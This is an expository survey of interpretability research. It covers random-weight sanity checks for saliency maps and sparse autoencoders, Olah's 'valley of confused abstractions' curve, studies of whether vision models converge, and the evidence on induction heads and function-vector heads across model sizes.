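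The convincing pictures seem to come from the image and the network's architecture. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model, produces very similar ones. The researchers also analyzed a network that slides a single small filter across the image. In that network, the gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes at edges, so the edges show up even if the filter is untrained.

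Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could have produced this result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a map of a random network may highlight the digit, just as a good map of a trained network should.

They therefore designed tasks where the right map would look different. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to identify which images were incomplete. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the correct label. Guided BackProp's maps now differed clearly between trained and random networks. In the espresso example, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both pictures.

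This shows that Guided BackProp is at least partly sensitive to the weights. Jia and colleagues' results also support this, because the scores for Guided GradCAM rose as their networks trained. Even so, if trained and random networks give nearly the same map of an ordinary photograph, such as one of a bird, a user can learn almost nothing from the map about what training added. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method that doesn't depend on the model, but they worry that the check is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods they tried can pass it.

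The linear model of the lamp shows how weak the randomisation test is. The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so randomising the weights changes the explanation and the method passes. But the original explanation, that neither switch matters, still doesn't help us understand the lamp.

### Sparse autoencoders and random transformers

The same question arises for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in language models. Researchers usually judge an SAE's features by asking a language model to describe what activates each one, then testing whether the description predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether high scores on this test indicate that the underlying transformer has learned anything.

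They used the Pythia models, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they trained SAEs on the trained model and on versions with random weights. As a control, they also replaced the input tokens' vectors with random noise, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Meta's Llama 3.1 70B write and test a description of each.

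For the largest model, descriptions of features were about as good for the random version, which could not predict text, as for the trained version. The two versions' scores overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance.

One possible reason is that text is already sparse, because any given word or topic appears only occasionally. Suppose the input to a layer is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a list of mostly zero coefficients and the columns of *D* are directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

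*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed, but the coefficients are the same and just as sparse. An SAE can therefore recover the coefficients even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

Features in random transformers typically responded to one token or a few, while those in trained transformers responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, which fits the idea that they become more abstract. The average score did not reflect this difference because single-token features are easy to describe correctly, as in "active on the word *Tuesday*". The researchers do not claim that SAEs find nothing real in trained models.

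Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which description scores clearly separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones. They found a gap in their smallest models too, but it narrowed as the models grew. So the evidence from small transformers that this measure detects learned features did not carry over to large ones. Another study they cite found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones, perhaps because useful chess concepts are less tied to single tokens.

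Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the transformer. They trained ordinary SAEs on two open language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with SAEs in which they kept some parts at or near random values.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
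| Describing the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a chosen concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is surprising because editing is a causal test. For example, the researchers changed SAE features to make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French.

However, the version that scored 0.79 on reconstruction was only partly random. Its directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular feature, but it can move to a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature and stay within that limit. SAEs with completely fixed parts did worse, scoring about 0.6 on reconstruction, and the version with fixed directions scored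 0.57 to 0.62 on editing. These scores are still respectable for random parts, but they are lower than a trained SAE's.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features so they could count how many an SAE recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four SAE designs each accounted for 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

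Some methods do much better on the random-weight test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a method that finds features directly in a transformer's own dimensions, without an SAE. In untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, the method found none of the 175 features tested. In an untrained Mistral 7B it found 11, which the paper attributes to similarities between the input tokens' vectors that remain after the random weights transform them.

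### What a random-weight control can establish

When a method gives the same result on trained and random networks, that result is not evidence of anything learned, though it may still be true. A random transformer does pass information about its input from layer to layer, and an SAE may describe that accurately. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of brain activity, explains that random-weight models test whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenization, and whatever the researchers fitted on top.

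*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the control for interpretability in general. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reports that, similarly, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a language model with random weights could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. Some pruning methods also find a circuit even for a nonsense task.

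The paper also calls passing this test "a low bar". A trained network may contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so researchers can arrive at incompatible explanations that all fit. These explanations may all differ from those of a random network, so the control cannot identify which is right.

Other controls can catch errors that this one misses. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) tested whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, could work out what a small network does from its weights. Some of the networks were untrained, and "untrained" was always an allowed answer, so if Claude confidently named a task for one of them, that would show it was guessing from prior expectations. The experimenters also reordered the units inside trained networks without changing the networks' behaviour. This should not change a faithful reading, but the check turned out to be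 too easy to reveal much.

Agreement between explanations of a weak model and a strong one is evidence of a shared mechanism only if a random network with the same architecture gives a different explanation. An edge map of a bird, for example, transfers perfectly from a weak image classifier to a strong one because it doesn't depend on either model. Even if the random network's explanation differs, the two models may share only what networks learn early in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests partially trained networks as a further control, which can help separate what a model learns early from what it learns as it becomes more capable.

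## Image classifiers from weak to strong

Networks with random weights are the weakest models, and linear models are often not much stronger. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggested that as models improve from these to state-of-the-art image classifiers, interpretability falls, rises and then falls again. He drew this as a curve for a talk around 2017. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, published the curve in November 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which sets out Olah's thinking as Hubinger understood it.

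### Olah's curve

The curve plots how easily people can interpret a model against how strong the model is. It starts high, with models like linear regression, whose coefficients are easy to read, then drops into a "valley of confused abstractions". Models in the valley lack the capacity to express the concepts their task requires, so they rely on muddled approximations. As models get stronger, their concepts become cleaner and more familiar, and the curve climbs until about human-level performance. Olah expected it to fall again beyond that point, because the models' concepts would still be crisp but alien to us.

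Hubinger doubted that interpretability would fall a second time. He thought the second fall reflected the limits of people working without AI assistance, and that with it interpretability might keep rising or level off.

Olah later listed the observations behind the curve in a comment on a forum post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. A network with no hidden layer, trained on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), is easy to understand. It is a linear model with one weight per pixel for each digit.
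2. An MNIST network with one hidden layer is very hard to understand.
3. Large convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, are perhaps slightly easier when trained on MNIST or on CIFAR, a set of tiny colour photographs. Some of their filters look sensible.
4. AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on the ImageNet photographs, is noticeably easier. Quite a few of its neurons respond to things a person can name.
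5. InceptionV1, from 2014, is easier again.

He warned that these observations are neither rigorous nor systematic, and that people shouldn't take the graph too seriously.

From the second item on the list to the fifth, the networks grow, their design changes, and the task goes from recognizing ten digits to recognizing a thousand kinds of object, but accuracy falls. A network with one hidden layer can classify well over 95% of MNIST digits correctly, while AlexNet's top prediction is correct for fewer than two-thirds of ImageNet photographs. So "strength" on Olah's axis is closer to capability than to accuracy, and the curve doesn't imply that the less accurate of two networks trained on the same photographs will be harder to interpret.

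### Why middling models might be hard to read

Olah gave several possible explanations and suspected that the truth is a mix of them. These explanations have very different consequences for transfer, though he was not writing about that.

His original idea was that weak models can't represent the right concepts. Suppose a weak network recognises dogs from fur texture, brown patches and grass because it can't represent a dog's head from every angle. A faithful explanation of that network would list those cues. A stronger network that can represent heads may not use them, so the explanation would not transfer. Two networks past the valley should both have the concept of a dog's head, so explanations would be more likely to transfer between them.

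Overfitting is another possible explanation. A network that is large for its dataset can memorise particular training images, and its features may then respond to accidental details of those images. ImageNet is harder to memorise than MNIST, which could be why ImageNet networks look cleaner. If so, the match between a network and its data matters more than the network's strength. A small network trained on plenty of varied images could then be a better guide to a large network than another large one that has memorised its training set.

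Superposition is the explanation for the weak network's confusing neurons that offers the most hope for transfer. The weak network may have many of the same features as the strong one, but mixed together across fewer neurons, which would make the neurons hard to interpret even if the features are clear. If SAEs can separate the features, the findings could hold in both networks. Olah added that overfitting might make superposition worse, because overfitted features are active on very few images and so can overlap with little harm.

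Finally, the pattern may be peculiar to vision models, or only to the ones Olah studied, in which case it implies nothing about language models. He thinks superposition is the main difficulty in language models, because language features are typically much sparser than visual ones.

### Nine networks, starting where Olah's list ends

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured interpretability instead of relying on impressions. They had reason to hope that scale would improve it, because larger networks have more units and so less need for superposition, and networks trained on more data tend to make more human-like decisions.

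The study used nine networks. The smallest and oldest was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The others were DenseNet-201, WideResNet-50, a vision transformer called ViT-B, an ordinary ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading images, and versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained with CLIP, a method that matches pictures to their captions. The two CLIP networks learned from 400 million images, compared with about one million in ImageNet.

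The researchers picked 84 random units from each network. (In a convolutional network, a unit is one output channel of a layer.) For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant then chose which of two new photographs activates it more, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In one condition the reference images were photographs, and in the other they were synthetic images that an algorithm had optimised to activate the unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

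With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and the scores were unrelated to ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from about 60% to 85%. ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, the newest designs, scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet. Networks whose decisions were more like people's were no easier to interpret.

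With synthetic references, people did worse on every network tested, and their scores seemed to fall as the networks' accuracy rose. That decline is harder to interpret because earlier researchers had developed the method for making these images mainly on GoogLeNet, the oldest network tested. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the method's most important settings for each network but could not revisit every choice, so it may still favour GoogLeNet.

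A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs were among the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation, scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic references they fell almost to chance. People had learned how units respond at their extremes but little about how they respond otherwise.

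This experiment tests only the part of the curve to the right of InceptionV1, the last network on Olah's list, and provides no evidence that the climb continues there. It can't establish whether the valley exists, because it includes neither a small MNIST network nor AlexNet. It also doesn't establish the second fall, since the slightly lower scores of the newest networks could be due to their design. Because the participants judged single units, a strong network with clean features in superposition would have scored badly.

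There is some evidence that more accurate image classifiers have clearer concepts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which uses automatic measures of concept clarity, reports that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually score lower. But vision transformers, which are not weak models, usually score lower too.

### Features instead of units

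In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the two-photograph task. They reran it for two of the networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, apparently because the weakly activating images let them rule out one of the answers.

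ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer was about 27 points above its new baseline and ResNet-50 only about 23. So a gap of a few points between networks in the 2023 results means very little. Baselines that differ by six points could have hidden a modest benefit from scale, though a large one would probably still have been visible.

Colin and colleagues then designed tasks that participants can't solve by elimination. They used SAEs to extract features from six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) are foundation models, which learn from much larger collections without such labels and serve as a base for many tasks. Participants saw examples of a feature and either clicked where they expected it to appear in a new image or described it in words. The researchers analysed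 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Network | Locating the feature (50 = chance) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models were harder to interpret than ViT-B, which is about their size. The researchers found no correlation between interpretability and performance on any benchmark they examined, although with six networks they could have detected only a very strong one. Interpretability did correlate with how concentrated a feature's activity was within the image and how well the network's broad categories matched human ones.

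SAEs did not remove these differences, which suggests that superposition doesn't fully explain them, at least among strong networks. But superposition probably matters for single units. Colin and colleagues report that Zimmermann's group, in a later automated study, traced most of the differences between networks to a minority of units that were very hard to read, and linked those units to superposition.

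The confidence column is a reason for caution about Olah's list, which records his impressions of how readable networks seem. People felt most confident about DINOv2, the network whose features they were worst at locating. An expert's impressions may be better than those of people recruited online, but nobody has checked Olah's in this way for the networks in the valley.

### Small language models don't fit the curve

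Neel Nanda, who led the study of the modular addition network, objected that the curve looks wrong for language models. In an exchange quoted in *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, he said that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, "which is completely unlike images".

The post's author tried to defend the curve by placing one-layer transformers on its left-hand side, with linear regression, and today's large language models in the valley. This could be right, but it makes the curve hard to refute. Without an independent way to tell where the valley begins, any easy-to-read model can go at one end and any hard-to-read model in the middle. In vision, adding one hidden layer was enough to enter the valley, and a one-layer transformer is already more complicated than a network with one hidden layer.

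Another comment in the thread proposes a reason for the difference. Tokens are discrete, and discrete inputs may lend themselves to clean, logical algorithms. An image network has to use much of its capacity to turn pixel brightness into anything meaningful, and a small one may not have enough.

Another reply to Nanda is that the vertical axis should perhaps show the total amount of capability that people can explain, rather than the share. Suppose researchers can explain 9 of the 10 things a tiny model does, and 500 of the 10,000 things a large one does. The share falls from 90% to 5%, but the total rises. Nanda's observation and an upward curve could then both be right.

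But the total is the wrong measure for predicting what a strong model will do, because the other 9,500 abilities are still unexplained. It doesn't measure transfer either, because the 500 explained abilities might include the tiny model's 9, or the large model might do those things differently.

### Are strong models all alike?

If the first explanation of the valley is right, strong networks should resemble one another because they have found the right concepts, and weak ones should differ because there are many ways to get them wrong. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues something very similar, that as networks get better, they converge on a shared way of representing the world, whatever their design, training data or objective. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

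A representation here is the vector a network assigns to each input, and two networks represent things alike if they treat the same inputs as similar. To measure this, take a set of images and find each image's *k* nearest neighbours among the vectors of network A, then do the same for network B. The alignment score is the average over images of

(number of neighbours in common) / *k*

If *k* is 10 and the two networks share four neighbours for a typical image, the score is 0.4. The score depends only on which neighbours each image has, so the networks' vectors can have different lengths and their axes can mean different things.

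Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision networks by how well they did on a benchmark of varied visual tasks, then measured alignment within each group on photographs of places. The better a group performed, the more aligned its members were.

They suggest three causes for this convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They don't expect convergence in systems built for one narrow purpose, which can rely on shortcuts.

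Under this hypothesis, each weak model is weak in its own way, so an explanation of one may not hold even in another weak model, but findings from a fairly strong model should hold better in a stronger one.

#### Tests across images and text

Several later studies test the bolder part of the claim, that vision and language models converge on each other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks' representations have nothing in common. Wider networks have longer vectors, which inflates measures of overall similarity. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a high score is more likely to arise by chance.

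To correct for this, they shuffled which image went with which caption, recomputed the scores many times and counted only similarity above that baseline. The correlation with language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one widely used measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

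*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and overall similarity is misleading. It compares the networks' minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the smallest total length that connect all the items. A tree covers the whole dataset, but like the neighbour score it records only which items are linked. Agreement on these links also tended to rise with model size, but it weakened when the lengths of the links had to match too.

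Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, are more sceptical of the hypothesis. With 1,024 image–caption pairs, a vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million pairs, they shared 0.8%. When few items are available, two networks may agree that one car is nearest to another because there are no other cars. Agreement between vision models fell much less in the same test. This makes the hypothesis more plausible within vision than across images and text, but the test used good vision models, so it doesn't show how weak ones compare.

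#### Tests within vision

The evidence on weak and strong vision networks conflicts. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports, as Huh and colleagues do, that vision networks become more alike as their performance improves. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that how alike two networks look can depend on the images used to compare them, and that how much the images matter varies with how the networks were trained.

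In the largest test, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision networks on 22,248 photographs of objects. They broke down each network's pattern of similarities among the images into 50 dimensions, each of which groups certain images together, such as animals or red things. They scored each dimension by how consistently it reappears in the other networks. A network's average score was unrelated to its ImageNet accuracy (a correlation of −0.04 across 101 networks) or its size (0.08).

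This is hard to reconcile with the claim that strong models are alike. The scores compare each network with all the others, including weak ones, but that shouldn't hide the effect, because strong networks that matched one another would still have higher averages than weak ones that matched nothing. The choice of performance measure may explain some of the conflict, since ImageNet accuracy measures performance on one task and Huh and colleagues used many. Consistent with their argument about generality, 25 networks that each learned a single visual task from the same images had unusually few shared dimensions.

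Mahner and colleagues also asked people to label the dimensions. People could make no sense of 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. So the parts of a vision network that people can interpret tend to be the parts that other networks also have. Since accuracy made no difference, a weaker network's interpretable parts may be a reasonable guide to those of a stronger one.

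However, when the researchers removed dimensions one at a time, the shared ones were no more important to a network's overall pattern of similarities than the unshared ones. Someone could therefore explain everything readable in a weak network, find all of it again in a strong one, and still miss a large part of how the strong network organises images.

#### Alien concepts

Comparisons with brains bear indirectly on Olah's second fall. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports that among 43 networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones were less like the visual cortex of monkeys (correlation −0.70), which is roughly what a drift towards alien concepts would look like. But *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), which trained versions of DINOv3 from scratch, found that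 the largest ones with the most training on everyday photographs were the most similar to human brains. The drift may therefore come from pushing for accuracy on a single benchmark rather than from strength in general. Similarity to a brain also doesn't measure how readable a network is, so neither result settles whether the second fall is real.

#### The same representation by a different route

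Even if networks converged perfectly on the same representations, they might still compute them differently. In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) followed images through vision networks layer by layer to see whether the networks reach similar representations by similar steps. Layers at similar depths were the most alike, but large differences remained. Networks trained as classifiers discarded information about low-level image statistics in their final layers, while the others kept it. Transformers changed the representation more smoothly from layer to layer than convolutional networks did.

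An explanation of what a weak network represents could therefore transfer to a strong one even when an explanation of its mechanism does not. Testing whether the mechanism transfers requires comparing the networks' components directly, as researchers have done for circuits that recur across language models.

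## Induction heads from two-layer models to seven billion parameters

Induction heads are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers have found them in models with two layers and in models with 20 billion parameters. Studies of the smallest models correctly indicated that these heads account for most of those models' learning from context. This is mostly untrue of large models for the kind of learning from context that most people care about, although many readers assumed it was true.

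### How an induction head completes a pattern

Suppose a model has read "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs" and has to predict the next token. If each word is one token, two attention heads in different layers do the work:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token before it. The vector at "Dursley" now also carries the information that "Mrs" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "Mrs", with these records. The record at "Dursley" matches, so the head puts most of its attention there. Researchers call this prefix matching.
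3. The head copies "Dursley" to the current position, which raises the logit for "Dursley" as the next token.

The general rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training. Step 2 uses the output of step 1, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers to do this.

The rule can also make predictions worse. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that once induction heads had formed, a model became less accurate at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

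### The evidence in 2022

The team worked at Anthropic and included Chris Olah and Neel Nanda. They wanted to know whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights.

People measure this ability in two ways. In few-shot learning, the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, and the measure is accuracy on a new case. The other measure uses ordinary text, where later tokens are easier to predict than earlier ones because the model has more to go on. Olsson and colleagues chose the second because it doesn't depend on which tasks the researcher picks. Their score was

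loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

averaged over many texts.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short window early in training, and induction heads formed in the same window. (A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.) One-layer models showed neither change, but they improved too when the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer could also do the previous-token step.

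The strongest evidence came from ablations in small models with attention heads but no MLP neurons, where almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The team had no ablations for its full-scale models, which had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. For those, it relied mainly on the timing and on a few examples of heads in the largest model that passed the test for induction heads but also did something more abstract. One of these heads helped translate between English, French and German.

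The paper grades its own evidence:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP neurons | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The paper also says that extrapolating to models many orders of magnitude larger "is something one should do with caution". It notes that larger models have more heads, so other mechanisms could form at the same time as induction heads and, above some size, account for more of the learning.

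Their score is also of limited use for studying strong models, because it came out nearly the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion weights. Large models predict better throughout a text, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. A complete explanation of how models improve between the 50th token and the 500th, which the score measures, would therefore leave out most of what makes the large model a better predictor.

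### How readers dropped the caution

Some later authors kept the original wording. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes the 2022 evidence as "detailed (but indirect)". Others were less careful. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, cites Olsson and colleagues among studies that "have demonstrated the causal relationships" between induction heads and in-context learning. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of AI safety, describes the heads as "believed to be critical". *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) says the 2022 paper showed that ablating induction heads "wipes out most in-context learning".

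That last statement is fair for small attention-only models measured by their loss on later tokens. But it leaves out both the models' size and the measure, and by then most people used "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning.

### Function-vector heads

The correct completion of the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" is "late", which appears nowhere in the prompt, so copying is little help. The model has to infer that the task is to give opposites. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, which the paper calls a function vector.

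They looked for these heads as follows:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for one task, and average each head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, as in "hot: short, tall: cold, early:", so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1.

The head's score is

P(right answer, with the replacement) − P(right answer, without it)

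averaged over prompts and tasks. If the replacement raises the probability of "late" from 5% to 20%, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt.

In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring of its 448 heads and summed their average outputs to get a function vector for each task. Adding this vector to the model's activations while it read a prompt with no examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the same procedure raised it from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given examples, so they show how much of the examples' benefit the vector can replace.

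Function-vector heads look like induction heads because they attend mostly to the answers in the examples, but not all of them behave like induction heads on other repeated text.

### Twelve models compared

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four GPT-2 models (117 million to 1.6 billion), and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

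To score heads for induction, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50, and measured how much attention each head paid to the token an induction head should attend to. They used Todd and colleagues' method to score heads for function vectors on 26 tasks. They then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 other tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly distinct. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

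The correlation complicates ablation, because if many function-vector heads are in the top tenth for induction, removing that tenth removes them too. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top heads on each score, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy most, but removing induction heads also hurt it more than removing random heads. They therefore repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa.

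With these exclusions, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it severely. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened as models grew.

By contrast, in models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads worsened later-token loss more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either type did little more harm than removing random heads.

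The mechanism found in two-layer models therefore also exists in larger ones, where it still helps predict later tokens. Its importance for few-shot accuracy does not carry over. There is evidence that other circuits also keep their algorithm across model sizes, but that alone does not show how much they matter in a larger model.

### Why the studies disagreed

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons for the conflict with earlier work: the choice of measure, the correlation between the two kinds of head, and model size. They consider the measure the most important, but the main reason seems to differ from one earlier study to another.

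Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning with a later-token score, which is how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. They never claimed to explain few-shot accuracy in general, so much of the apparent conflict comes from readers applying findings about the score to few-shot accuracy. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, provide further evidence that the two quantities differ. They trained a one-billion-parameter model and saw the usual sudden jump in the later-token score. The jump disappeared when they recomputed the score using only tokens that the model could not have predicted by copying, which suggests that the original score mostly tracked copying.

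Neither the measure nor model size can explain the conflict with *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024). Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy, and their models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, were larger than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested. In one task, the prompt labelled sequences like "X H X H" as "Foo" and random letters as "Bar", and the model had to label a new sequence. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut this to 59.7%, not far above guessing, while removing a random 1% cut it only to 85.9%. Removing the top 1% from InternLM2-20B cut its accuracy from 88.1% to 73.4%.

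Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads from the heads they removed, so losing those may explain some of the drop in accuracy. In another test, they left the heads in place and blocked only the attention pattern typical of induction, and Llama's accuracy fell almost as far, to 65.3%. This isn't clear evidence for induction specifically, because the block could also have disabled function-vector heads. In this task it covered attention to the example labels, where those heads mostly attend too.

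The tasks may matter too. "Foo" and "Bar" are already in the prompt, so a model can answer by copying the right label, whereas many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as naming a country's capital, require a word that isn't in the prompt. Induction heads may still be important in large models when copying is enough. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on artificial token sequences, removing all the induction heads reduced performance to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The performance of a 3-billion-parameter model fell sharply but stayed above chance.

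The evidence about size is weaker than the headline result suggests. The claim that both kinds of head matter equally in small models rests on one model with 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head. That model's function-vector scores were very low, perhaps because it is too small to form function-vector heads. Across the twelve models, function-vector scores did not rise consistently with size. The widening gap in the ablation results is better evidence, but the largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, and GPT-3, released in 2020, was 25 times larger.

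Besides size, the way a model gets its depth can affect how much it relies on induction heads and function-vector heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ablations on three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer with 3 billion weights. Another reached the same depth by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers during training, and the third ran some of its layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance and induction heads more for the later-token score, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But the other two models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary transformer did. They were also better at solving school mathematics problems from examples, so a more capable model does not always rely less on induction heads.

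### Do function-vector heads begin as induction heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also examined the Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head shifted from a high function-vector score to a high induction score.

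The paper conjectures that induction is a simple mechanism that helps the model learn a better one, which then replaces it. If so, work on small models would still help explain how the more important mechanism develops in larger ones. As the paper acknowledges, the conjecture doesn't account for function-vector heads that never scored high on induction. The paper also considers the possibility that function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. If they did, removing the ones with low induction scores should do little harm, but it does a lot.

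They suggested testing the conjecture by removing induction heads during training, and Şahin and colleagues did something close to this. They trained a second billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on the 31.7% of tokens that it could have predicted by copying. After 5,000 steps, it could continue a repeated random sequence only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 93.5% for a control trained with errors ignored on the same number of random tokens. Only one of the altered model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at any point in training, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

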